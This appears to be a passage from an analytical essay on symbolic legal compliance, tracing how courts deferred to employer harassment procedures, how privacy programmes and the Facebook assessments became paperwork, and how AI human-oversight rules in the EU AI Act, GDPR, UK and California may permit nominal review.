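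The sample of opinions may also be unrepresentative, because most discrimination complaints end without one when the parties settle or the employee gives up. Krieger and colleagues think this makes their estimates conservative, since lawyers may turn away employees who never used an internal procedure, and those employees' losses do not appear in the data. But selection could also make the estimates too high. If employers with obviously defective procedures usually settled, the cases that reached a judge would involve better procedures and weaker claims, and employers would win more of them for good reason. Changes in which cases settled could also produce part of the upward trend. In 1986, for example, the Supreme Court encouraged lower courts to use summary judgment more, which may have changed both which cases settled and what opinions judges wrote.

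Krieger and colleagues finally reply that their argument does not depend on the direction of causation. Even if judges add the structures as an afterthought, other employers and their lawyers read opinions in which companies with policies win, and conclude that policies protect them. This is a good reply about employers' behaviour, and legal endogeneity requires little more than that belief to keep ineffective structures in use. The direction of causation matters more for the remedy. If judges only use the structures to justify decisions they would have made anyway, persuading them to examine the structures more closely would change what they write but might not help many employees win.

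### How the Supreme Court made the structures part of the law

Judges had been deferring to these structures for years without any rule requiring it. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court even rejected the argument that an employer could escape liability for harassment merely because it had a grievance procedure that the employee had not used. But in June 1998, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Court gave employers a defence that depends largely on such procedures.

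Both cases were about when an employer is liable for harassment by a supervisor. If the harassment leads to a tangible action such as dismissal or demotion, the employer is liable. Otherwise it can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided or to avoid harm in some other way. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Sexual Harassment and Employment Discrimination Under Title VII* likewise notes that courts consider whether the employee used opportunities to report the harassment.

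Marshall (2005) recounts in *Idle Rights* that Kimberly Ellerth knew Burlington had a policy against sexual harassment but never complained to other supervisors. The Supreme Court allowed her claim to continue but gave Burlington the chance to prove the new defence. Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard, won her case because the city of Boca Raton had never distributed its policy to the beach staff. The Court therefore considered whether the city's policy could have worked, and its test requires reasonable care, not just a written policy.

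The Supreme Court left the lower courts to define reasonable care. Lawton (2004) argues in *Operating in an Empirical Vacuum* that these courts let employers limit their liability by doing little more than issuing a policy and a grievance procedure that lets employees bypass a harassing supervisor. Employers then had little reason to keep records of complaints, check what happened afterwards, or assess whether the procedure worked. A benefits agency with a similar defence would have little reason to measure its catch rate, since the figure could only weaken a defence that the log already provided.

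The defence also gives an employer a reason to prefer a complaint procedure that people do not use, because the employer has to prove that the employee unreasonably failed to use it. In *The Protection Illusion*, Cruz (2025) studied harassment policies in low-wage industries such as restaurants and retail. Some policies were full of legal jargon or behind a password, and others required employees to report immediately or warned that the company might punish reports not made in good faith. If these conditions discourage an employee from complaining, the employee may later lose in court for not having complained.

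Cruz gives several examples of courts that paid little attention to such obstacles. In *Baldwin v. Blue Cross/Blue Shield* (2007), a federal appeal court held that "a reasonable result cures an unreasonable process", so a defective investigation did not matter if the employer dealt with the harassment reasonably in the end. The court did consider the result, so this was not simply deference, and the rule may even be sensible if the aim is to stop harassment rather than to have perfect procedures. But in *Trahanas v. Northwestern University* (2023), another appeal court said it was irrelevant whether an employee had read the harassment policy, because she had received a copy and her job required her to read it. Those facts show that the university distributed the policy, but not whether it helped anyone to report harassment.

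The 1998 decisions cannot explain most of the growth in deference that Edelman and colleagues found, because their sample ends in 1999. But the decisions make later evidence harder to interpret. For *Working Law*, Edelman added samples of opinions from 2004, 2009 and 2014, when a judge who discussed a harassment policy was often applying a Supreme Court test. Judges in harassment cases would therefore often refer to structures and find them relevant even if they had become more sceptical of them. Only deference remains a useful measure in those cases, because the test still requires the judge to ask whether the employer took reasonable care.

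### Rulings that examined the structures

Some later courts have been more demanding. Cruz describes *Minarsky v. Susquehanna County* (2018), in which a part-time secretary said her supervisor had harassed her for almost four years. She had not reported him because she feared retaliation and needed her income to care for a sick child. The trial judge held that her failure to report was unreasonable as a matter of law, since the county had a policy. The appeals court reversed, relying on what the public had learned from the #MeToo movement about why people do not report harassment. But both courts credited the county for its written policy without discussing whether the reporting procedure was reasonable.

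In *Torres v. Central Avenue Nissan* (2021), the judge considered the wording of the car dealer's policy, which said that the company might discipline an employee if its investigation found a complaint to be without merit. The owners had usually investigated complaints themselves, and one of them was the man Torres accused. The judge ruled that a jury could find her silence reasonable. Leopold had also pointed to a policy that gave the accused man a role in handling the complaint, but had lost.

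The change may extend beyond a few cases. Cruz cites a 2023 study by Li, Hall and Martinez, which found that district courts became much more likely to rule for employees after the beginning of November 2017, just after #MeToo spread. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges can only become more deferential. It still fits the broader idea that judges absorb their view of compliance from society, but here the new ideas came from employees who described their experiences publicly rather than from personnel managers.

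Judges also depend on what lawyers bring to their attention. Nakamura (2023), a US Justice Department lawyer and former research assistant to Edelman, writes in the tribute *Laurie Edelman* that judges and regulators have heavy caseloads and little time to search a long record for flaws. In Nakamura's experience, it is therefore important for lawyers to point out explicitly where a structure fails. This may help explain why judges deferred more when employees lacked clout, since an employee with few resources is less likely to have a lawyer who can investigate the employer's procedures.

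Krieger and colleagues recommend that judges make such investigations easier during discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. Employees' lawyers should find out how the employer applied its procedure to other people, whether it designed the procedure to control bias, and whether the procedure has ever been shown to work. Most of that evidence is in the employer's files, if the employer has collected it.

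## How the same pattern appeared in privacy law

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Its main privacy regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that took on the role by using its power to act against "unfair and deceptive" business practices. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) argued that companies were responding to both the GDPR and the FTC with symbolic structures, and that privacy law was going through the process Edelman had described in employment law.

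Waldman, a law professor, spent twenty months interviewing engineers, lawyers and privacy officers. Waldman also interviewed companies that sell compliance products, watched demonstrations of those products, and read trade journals and law firms' blogs. Waldman met many interviewees at industry conferences, and some of them suggested others. A sample like this can show how a structure loses its purpose inside a company, but not how many companies this happens in.

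### Vague goals and precise paperwork

Article 25 of the GDPR requires privacy "by design and by default", which roughly means that a company should build privacy into a product from the start. Waldman points out that neither the regulation nor the early official guidance explained what a designer had to do. European regulators told makers of internet-connected devices little more than to put privacy "at the forefront of product development". Similarly, the FTC repeatedly accused companies of failing to give customers "adequate" notice of what they did with data, but never defined adequacy.

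Edelman's account begins with ambiguous law, but Waldman adds that precise rules can cause the same problem if they only require a procedure. The GDPR requires companies to keep records of how they use personal data and, before a high-risk use, to complete a data protection impact assessment, which is a written study of the dangers to the people concerned. A company can be quite sure that it has completed the assessment but may never be sure that its product has privacy by design, so its staff have a reason to put their effort into the document.

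These procedural duties also make deference harder to recognise than in employment law. A judge who took a grievance procedure as proof of fair treatment was relying on something Title VII never required. The GDPR does require many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, so a regulator who checks for one is enforcing the law. The regulator defers when it treats the officer's presence as evidence that the company meets its other duties. Human oversight mandates create the same difficulty because they require a human reviewer.

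Waldman discusses a counter-argument by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who expects the GDPR's vague terms to become clear as regulators interpret them. Some guidance has been quite specific. The British regulator, for example, advised that companies could obtain valid consent by offering two equally prominent choices. Waldman replies that companies usually interpret the law first. The FTC brought only about ten privacy cases a year, and investigations are slow, so a company's reading of a rule may be well established before any official rejects it.

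### Whose risk counts

In the GDPR, "risk" mainly means the danger to the people whose data a company holds. All the privacy professionals and lawyers Waldman asked knew this. But one company lawyer said that many of the programmes he had seen dealt with risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits and having to testify before Congress. A partner at a large law firm agreed that risk programmes often turned into this.

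The two meanings can lead to different decisions. Suppose a company keeps five years of its customers' location history. An adviser concerned about the customers would ask whether the company needs these records, since a stalker could use them if they leaked. An adviser concerned about the company would ask how likely a regulator is to object, and might recommend keeping the records and documenting the reasons.

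Waldman concedes that talking about corporate risk can be useful. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, which gets the attention of executives who might otherwise see privacy as an obstacle to profit. It also gives privacy officers more say in decisions. Personnel managers had similarly gained influence by warning employers about lawsuits.

### How the structures lost their purpose

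Privacy policies are the most familiar structure. They were meant to tell people how a company would use their data, so that they could decide whether to deal with that company. But most are long and full of legal language, and Waldman cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. He also cites a survey by Turow and colleagues in which more than half of the Americans questioned believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share customers' information with anyone. A policy can therefore reassure people who have not read it, even if it describes sharing they would object to.

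Impact assessments were meant to help a company decide whether to go ahead with a planned use of data. According to Waldman, they become mere paper trails when staff treat completing them as the goal. The same can happen to internal reviews of new products. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Another former engineer thought that the privacy team did not want to hinder creative work. This would be a means-ends gap, since the review took place. However, the engineers saw only the end of the process, and a privacy team could check the same boxes after a serious examination.

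Companies appointed privacy officers to speak up for customers, and the officers set up training so engineers would consider privacy when designing products. Waldman found in interviews that many engineers still made privacy decisions case by case and prioritized speed and efficiency. The officers often lacked the power to insist. "We really serve two masters: the regulators and our bosses," a former chief privacy officer said, explaining that a chief executive could sideline an officer who went too far. Many equal-opportunity officers had been in the same position.

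Other companies began to sell compliance as a product. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade body, listed 51 privacy technology vendors in 2017 and 192 in 2018, though part of the rise may reflect a more thorough list. Some vendors sold templates and checklists, and others sold software that kept records for audits. Waldman argues that such tools reduce the law to whatever a programmer can put into code. But some of them did help companies comply. The GDPR lets people ask for a copy of their data, and a large company could hardly find it all without software.

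Eleven of the thirteen compliance professionals Waldman asked agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Waldman worries that such records discourage customers and regulators from pursuing a complaint. The interviews are good evidence of why companies keep the records, but they do not establish that the records led anyone to give up a complaint. Detailed records can also help an investigator prove that a company knew about a problem.

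Advisers still differ on what companies should have ready for a regulator. When California's privacy agency began auditing companies in particular sectors, the software vendor Ketch, in *What is a privacy tabletop exercise*, recommended building a "demonstrable privacy program story" out of policies, checklists, training and evidence. Kayo, Chong and Myers, lawyers at Freshfields, advised businesses to test whether working procedures backed up their policies. Ketch also expected the auditors to ask how things worked in practice, which would be a problem for a company that had only a good story.

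### The Facebook order

The FTC has very limited power to fine a company for a first privacy offence. It usually negotiates a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts duties and faces penalties if it breaks them. Facebook's order, which became final in 2012, barred the company from misrepresenting how much access it gave outsiders to users' information. IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future* explains that Facebook also had to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme within 180 days, and then every two years for 20 years.

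These assessments were supposed to give the FTC an expert's view of what was happening inside the company. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, which looked at samples of data as well as written policies and gave a favourable first assessment. In its report for 2015 to 2017, PwC again concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness".

By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, pointed this out after getting a redacted copy of the report (EPIC, 2018). According to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, the data was collected from 2014 to 2016, so much of the collection fell within the period PwC had assessed.

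One reason is that PwC did not carry out an audit in the strict sense. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains that an auditor measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, whereas an assessor certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. Facebook changed its standard from one assessment to the next, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The accounting profession's rules required only a "reasonable basis" for the assessor's conclusions, and in practice a written policy often met that requirement.

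Google was under a similar order, and Waldman examined the evidence behind its first assessment. The assessor reported that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, in words that closely followed the FTC's order, and cited Google's own answers to questions as support. The public version of the report is redacted and may omit better evidence. But if Waldman is right, the FTC asked whether Google was complying and received little more than Google's assurance that it was. The equivalent in the benefits agency would be an outside assessor asking the managers whether the reviewer reads the files and then certifying that the reviewer does.

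The weakness of the arrangement was publicly known. According to IAPP's *New white paper explores FTC privacy audits*, the former FTC lawyer Megan Gray urged the agency in a 2018 white paper to reject vague reports on terms the company had selected. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this work "on the cheap".

The favourable assessments did not protect Facebook once the scandal became public. The FTC opened an investigation, accused the company of breaking the order, and in July 2019 announced a settlement with a $5 billion penalty. In the employment cases, by contrast, the employer's procedure helped it to win. The FTC had relied on weak assessments while nothing seemed wrong, but stopped relying on them when it had evidence from elsewhere. A regulator that works this way may punish the worst failures but miss those that no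 journalist or whistleblower discovers.

Waldman welcomed the 2019 settlement's requirement that executives certify Facebook's compliance, but complained that assessors could still work entirely from documents Facebook gave them. The FTC, however, said the new terms required assessors to gather and test evidence themselves and barred them from relying mainly on management's assertions. Even so, assessors can test only what they know about, and most of the relevant information is inside the company.

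### Whether regulators and courts deferred

Waldman's other examples of deference are less convincing. When the FTC sued the online shop Toysmart, it mentioned that the company displayed a privacy seal from an outside certification body, which Waldman sees as a sign that the seal was gaining legal weight. But the FTC was suing the company, so it had hardly accepted the seal as proof of compliance. In the terms of Edelman's study, this is reference and perhaps relevance, but not deference. The FTC later sued the best-known issuer of such seals, TRUSTe, for failing to recheck companies every year as it had promised.

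The FTC also judged companies' data security by the usual practice in their industry. For instance, it accused the advertising company ValueClick of not encrypting data "consistent with industry standards". Waldman objects that this lets companies collectively decide how much security the law requires. This is close to what legal endogeneity predicts, although the FTC used the industry's standard to accuse a company rather than to excuse one. Whether such a standard protects customers depends on how good the industry's usual practice is.

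More recent FTC orders may leave less room for interpretation. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order's requirement of "reasonable" security was too vague. Adams's *From Reasonable to Particular* describes the rise of specific technical safeguards in the agency's settlements. A regulator can more easily check for a safeguard it has named, but it also has to choose one that works.

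There is much less evidence of judicial deference in privacy law than in employment law. Edelman and colleagues counted deference in a large random sample of opinions, while Waldman gives selected examples and accepts that legal endogeneity in privacy is still difficult to assess. There are also fewer suitable rulings. The FTC settles nearly all its cases, and many private claims fail because the plaintiff cannot prove a concrete harm, so the judge never considers whether the company's privacy programme worked.

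Symbolic structures can also enter the law through legislation. Waldman's later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* examines the many privacy bills introduced in Congress and in 28 states over about four years. Most combined individual rights with internal compliance duties, such as impact assessments. Waldman argues that companies' practices had led lawmakers to equate privacy law with these measures. He notes that some of the practices are older than the GDPR, in reply to the objection that legislators may simply have copied it. If a legislature writes companies' existing structures into a statute, those structures become law without any judge having to defer to them.

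### Privacy officers who made a difference

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). For the American part, they interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. According to Waldman's summary, these officers treated the law as a minimum and described themselves as stewards of people's data. Some saw their main task as keeping the trust of customers and employees.

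Bamberger and Mulligan also compared the United States with four European countries. They found the deepest privacy practices in the United States and Germany, where the law left more for companies to work out. Companies in France and Spain had more detailed rules and tended to concentrate on meeting them. This finding conflicts with any simple version of legal endogeneity, in which vague law leads to empty structures. A company can meet a detailed rule and stop there, but an open-ended duty requires someone to keep judging what regulators and the public will expect, which can make a capable privacy officer influential.

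Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) describes companies in which privacy officers had much less influence. It draws on nearly four years of fieldwork, including interviews, observation of design work and reviews of internal procedures. Most privacy professionals sincerely wanted to protect people, but managers moved money away from privacy work, placed privacy advocates under unsympathetic superiors and kept their departments apart from the rest of the company. Engineers worked in small teams on narrow problems and came to think that privacy was somebody else's job. One head of product development told Waldman that "too much privacy" would stop the company from giving people fast access and convenience.

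Waldman thinks employees in such companies gradually come to see this as normal. If all their tasks involve drafting notices or completing forms, they start to think that this is what protecting privacy involves. Edelman similarly argues that managers can sincerely mistake a structure for compliance, but Waldman gives more weight to executives who deliberately keep privacy staff weak because the business depends on collecting data.

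The two sides differ partly because they asked different people. A privacy officer can describe what the company intends, while an engineer knows more about what reaches the product, and both accounts could be accurate for the same company. The officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study were leaders in their profession, so they probably had more authority than most. Waldman's interviews included people who had left their companies and may have been more critical than those who stayed. The hopeful research also came out before the GDPR created a large market for compliance products.

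Waldman also disagrees with Bamberger and Mulligan about what a privacy officer needs. Several of the officers Waldman interviewed wanted clearer rules so they could tell executives, "look, we have to do this". Bamberger and Mulligan's findings suggest that too many specific rules can reduce the job to filling in forms. Perhaps an officer whom executives already respect can make good use of an open-ended duty, while one without authority needs a specific rule to point to. Interviews alone cannot settle this, since neither side measured whether companies with stronger privacy officers used people's data differently.

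### What a good privacy programme would achieve

In *Industry Unbound*, Waldman argues that privacy professionals should do more than comply with the law as regulators and companies understand it. Douglas (2022), in a review of the book, found its argument compelling but unclear about what this would involve. Without an independent standard, it is hard to say that a structure is merely symbolic. A critic could call any programme symbolic simply because companies still collect a lot of data, which many privacy laws allow.

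Waldman's 2020 article offers the beginnings of a standard. It recommends judging managers by whether a new product collects as little data as necessary, uses it for a single purpose, and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. These criteria concern results rather than documents, but applying them still requires judgement. For example, a map application needs a user's location, but people could reasonably disagree about how long it should keep that information. The benefits agency's decisions are easier to assess, because the law usually determines whether a claimant is entitled to a payment and a second team can check.

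### Comparing apps with their privacy policies

Researchers can also avoid some of these disagreements by testing whether companies do what their own documents say. A change in European law gave researchers a good opportunity to do this. From 2016, American companies that had certified themselves under the EU-US Privacy Shield could receive personal data from Europe. The EU's Court of Justice struck the scheme down on 16 July 2020, so app developers who had relied on it had to find another legal basis for sending data to the United States or stop sending it.

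*Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* (Zac, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) compares the privacy policies of more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish Google Play store with the data the apps actually sent abroad, observed with tools from computer security research. The policies and the transfers often did not match. The paper concludes that the usual methods of legal research, which rely on what companies report about themselves, may miss more than 70 per cent of violations.

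*Automating the GDPR Compliance Assessment for Cross-border Personal Data Transfers* (2021) classified 56 per cent of popular apps in one EU country as potentially non-compliant with the rules on sending personal data abroad. Many of the apps' privacy policies still cited the Privacy Shield after the EU's Court of Justice had struck it down.

This is stronger evidence of a gap between policy and practice than interviews, because it does not depend on anyone's memory or candour. But it does not establish why the gap exists. Developers often build apps with other companies' software, and the 2021 study found that some suppliers were not open about where they sent data. A small developer might therefore publish a false policy without knowing it. These results also do not settle the disagreement between Waldman on one side and Bamberger and Mulligan on the other. To settle it, researchers would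 need to compare the data flows of companies with powerful, weak or no privacy officers.

The app researchers did not need the companies' cooperation, since anyone with the right equipment can install an app and record what it sends. Nobody outside the benefits agency can directly observe whether its reviewer reads a claimant's documents, so a regulator would have to demand the case files to find out.

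## What AI oversight laws require and what they leave undefined

Many governments had written human oversight into their rules on algorithms before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, sorted 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts by what they required of the human. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, which are made without human involvement. Fourteen required human discretion. Canada's directive for federal agencies, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the effect on people is likely to be serious. The other seven required human input to be "meaningful", as a Washington State law does for government decisions that use facial recognition.

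Legislatures seldom wrote the most demanding wording. All 20 restrictions on solely automated decisions appeared in enacted or proposed laws, but only two of the seven documents that asked for "meaningful" input were laws or bills. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they suggested that a reviewer should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider other relevant information. Green's sample was not random, and ten of the 14 documents on discretion concerned American risk assessment tools, so the counts do not measure how common each approach is worldwide.

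### How a reviewer can legitimise a flawed system

Green argues that human oversight policies can do harm because they make people more willing to accept an algorithm but don't make it safer. An agency that could not defend letting a model refuse benefits on its own may find it easy to defend the same model if a person reviews its refusals. If the reviewer corrects few of the errors, the public has dropped its objection but gained little protection.

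A reviewer also gives managers and suppliers someone to blame. Austria's public employment service praised the algorithm it used to sort job seekers as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion" that staff would check. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, who had not chosen the system, for investigating badly. The officers could have been more careful, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

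The first part of the argument depends on evidence that reviewers rarely correct algorithms well, and that agencies would have given up or improved their systems if they could not have pointed to a reviewer. Green shows officials and suppliers citing human review in their defence, but some of them might have bought the same systems anyway and used them without a reviewer. The point about blame is stronger because, as Green notes, even a reviewer who catches most errors can draw attention away from the people who decided to use the system.

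### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Of the uses it permits, the AI Act regulates high-risk systems most strictly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, credit scoring, and some systems that control access to essential public services. The benefits agency's model would fall into the last group.

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is mainly about the provider. In the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* reproduces, people must be able to "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. Article 14(4) lists what the system's design must enable them to do:

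1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it misses, despite contrary evidence.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

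The provider must make these things possible, but the list does not require the overseer to do any of them well. The second item is especially modest, since the overseer need only be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output (in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). An overseer who is aware of this tendency could still approve a wrong refusal when tired.

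Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also doubt that authorities could easily enforce a duty about awareness of this bias. The provider of the benefits agency's model could add a clear over-reliance warning to every screen, but it would not control how many cases the agency gives its reviewer.

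The Act introduces the whole list with the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility is sensible, since a tool that ranks job applicants needs different controls from software in a surgical robot. But the Act does not specify how much understanding or monitoring is proportionate for a given use, and the provider makes the first judgement. For most high-risk uses in employment, credit and benefits, the provider also assesses its own system before selling it, so no outside body has to approve that judgement in advance.

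The deployer's main duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is closer to substantive compliance than a duty merely to appoint someone. The benefits agency would probably fail to meet this duty, because its reviewer lacks the authority to grant a claim without a manager's signature.

The article does not mention time. An authority could reasonably treat time as part of "support" and decide that 72 seconds is too little to check a claim. The agency could reply that support means software help and a supervisor to consult. The provider could prevent this dispute by specifying a maximum caseload in the instructions for use, since Article 14 lets it identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out and deployers have to follow those instructions. But a provider that sells its product partly as a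 way to save staff time has little reason to limit caseloads.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for some police, migration, border and asylum uses.

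An inspector can more easily check that there are two reviewers than judge whether either is competent, but the benefit of a second reviewer depends on how competent both are. If each reviewer catches 80 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they would catch 96 per cent (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). If each catches only 10 per cent, together they would catch 19 per cent. The true figures would probably be lower, because two people looking at the same pair of similar faces are likely to make the same mistake.

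### What an inspector can see

To tell real oversight from nominal oversight, an inspector would need to know what makes a reviewer effective. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective reviewer needs the power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

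An inspector can check parts of the first condition directly, by confirming that the software has an override function and pressing the stop button to see whether it works. But Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person make a difference, as when a workplace ignores the person's interventions by default. To find these, an inspector would have to trace some overrides and check whether the organisation carried them out.

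Knowledge is harder to check. A training certificate shows that the reviewer attended a course, and perhaps passed a test, but not that they would recognise an unusual claim that the model handles badly. Self-control includes staying attentive through hours of cases that the model nearly always gets right, which even a conscientious person may be unable to do if the job is dull enough. The fourth condition is a willingness to override, which a reviewer may lose if a manager complains about every claim they grant. None of the five abilities in Article 14(4) directly concerns the reviewer's intentions.

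Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, describes the Act as setting a standard of capability that regulators can observe only through procedure, such as whether someone was assigned and trained. Bauer has a commercial interest in the problem, as the owner of a compliance firm who proposes contracts under which providers would pay when oversight fails. Documents do show only procedure, but regulators could also test reviewers directly by giving them cases with known errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments, neither of which the Act requires.

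The standard is even less clear for AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual models of oversight assume identifiable moments when a person can intervene. In their example, an agent handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. If she approved each reply, she would lose most of the agent's benefit, but if she reviewed only weekly patterns, she could miss a breach of confidence.

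They propose that she also set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect its work and revise the rules. They argue that this is compatible with Article 14. Written rules would give an inspector something concrete to examine, but they could become a symbolic structure too. The inspector would still need to check whether the agent follows the rules and whether anyone revises them after a mistake.

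### Later deadlines and unfinished guidance

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit and benefits. For AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

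Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments did not fix this. People who want stronger oversight could also object to the delay, because it postpones the duties they value.

Some systems will have even longer to comply. A bank can keep using credit-scoring software that a provider put on the market before December 2027 without meeting the new duties, unless the software's design changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling copies of the unchanged version. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030, so the benefits agency could run its present system for several more years. This exemption spares organisations from replacing working systems all at once. But it could discourage a provider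 from redesigning a poor review screen, if doing so would count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act.

The European Union did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it weakened a related duty to train staff. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The EU's stated reason is that the old duty was a burden, particularly on smaller companies. An organisation can meet the new duty by running a suitable course, regardless of what its staff learn. For high-risk systems, though, Article 26(2) still requires competent overseers, so attending a course should not be enough.

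The regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product safety law gives equal or better protection and can replace parts of the Act. The Commission can limit Article 14 in this way. For machinery, the Act's requirements will instead move into separate machinery rules. These changes could avoid duplicate paperwork, but the Commission has not yet written the rules that will determine whether they preserve the same standard of oversight.

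Guidance on what adequate oversight involves is also incomplete. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 but sets no deadline. In May 2026, after missing a February deadline, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that guidance on how to comply was still to follow. Technical standards are late as well. By October 2026, only one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

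The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ..." (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because a person in the process does not change what the system is for. An employer therefore cannot escape the Act's high-risk duties by having someone approve each of the system's rejections.

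### Laws that stop applying when a person is involved

Under the GDPR, by contrast, adding a person to a decision can remove a duty, because Article 22 covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Organisations that use these exceptions must provide safeguards, which usually include the right to have a human intervene.

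If a person takes part in the decision, it is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Green points out that even a nominal reviewer could be enough under the letter of such laws, which gives organisations a reason to add one. To address this, the EU's data protection authorities issued guidance in 2018 that requires involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidance only interprets the article, which does not contain the word "meaningful", and courts decide what the article means.

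Under some guidance, a decision may also count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. This would expose a reviewer who confirms everything, but an organisation could respond by encouraging more overrides. If the benefits agency's reviewer reversed 20 of the 400 refusals at random, the override rate would match the model's 5 per cent error rate, but on average only one reversal would correct a mistake.

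In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, separately from the amendments to the AI Act. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender could then automate openly in more cases, and would have less reason to employ a nominal reviewer.

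The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most significant decisions by solely automated means if they provide safeguards. They must inform the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

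The British Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". European regulators had supplied the word "meaningful" in guidance, and the Act puts it in statute. The Act does not fully define the term, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. They could require that reviewers have enough time and information, or they could approve a form of review that is easy to document.

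Organisations that openly automate decisions may need human reviewers only for people who object. A reviewer who sees ten disputed cases a day can examine each more carefully than one who sees 400 cases. But Green argues that a right to human intervention puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom do not know about the right or cannot use it.

California describes the reviewer's job in more detail. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Businesses must give notice before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

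These duties apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A lender that organised review as the benefits agency does would fail this test, since its reviewer would see little beyond the recommendation and could not change the result alone. If the lender gave the reviewer complete files and full authority but only 72 seconds a case, it would be less certain to fail, because the regulations require analysis without specifying how long it should take or how often it should succeed.

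### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

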